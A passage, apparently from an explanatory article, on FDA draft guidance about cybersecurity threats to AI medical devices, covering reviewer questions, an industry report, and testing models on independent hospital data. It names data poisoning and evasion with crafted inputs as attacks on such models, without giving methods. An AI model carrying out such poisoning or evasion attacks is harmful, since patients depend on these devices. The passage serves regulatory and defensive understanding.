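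The FDA covered attacks on machine learning in a separate draft guidance in January 2025. It lists data poisoning first among the threats to AI devices, according to The National Law Review. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, says it gives seven examples, including evasion (fooling a model with crafted inputs). The guidance was still a draft after the February 2026 document came out.

FDA reviewers already seem to be acting on these concerns. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the agency now asks many more security questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning. Some of the questions are about devices that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The FDA has also recognised AAMI CR515:2025, an industry report on security problems specific to machine learning in medical devices.

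The FDA draft also covers failures that happen without an attacker. It recommends that developers test a model on data independent of its training data, for example from different hospitals, and check how it handles reasonably foreseeable changes in its input. A test on data from other hospitals exposed the pneumonia detector's shortcut. But testing for foreseeable changes, such as a new scanner or a noisier image, doesn't show how a model would perform against an attacker searching for the most harmful change.
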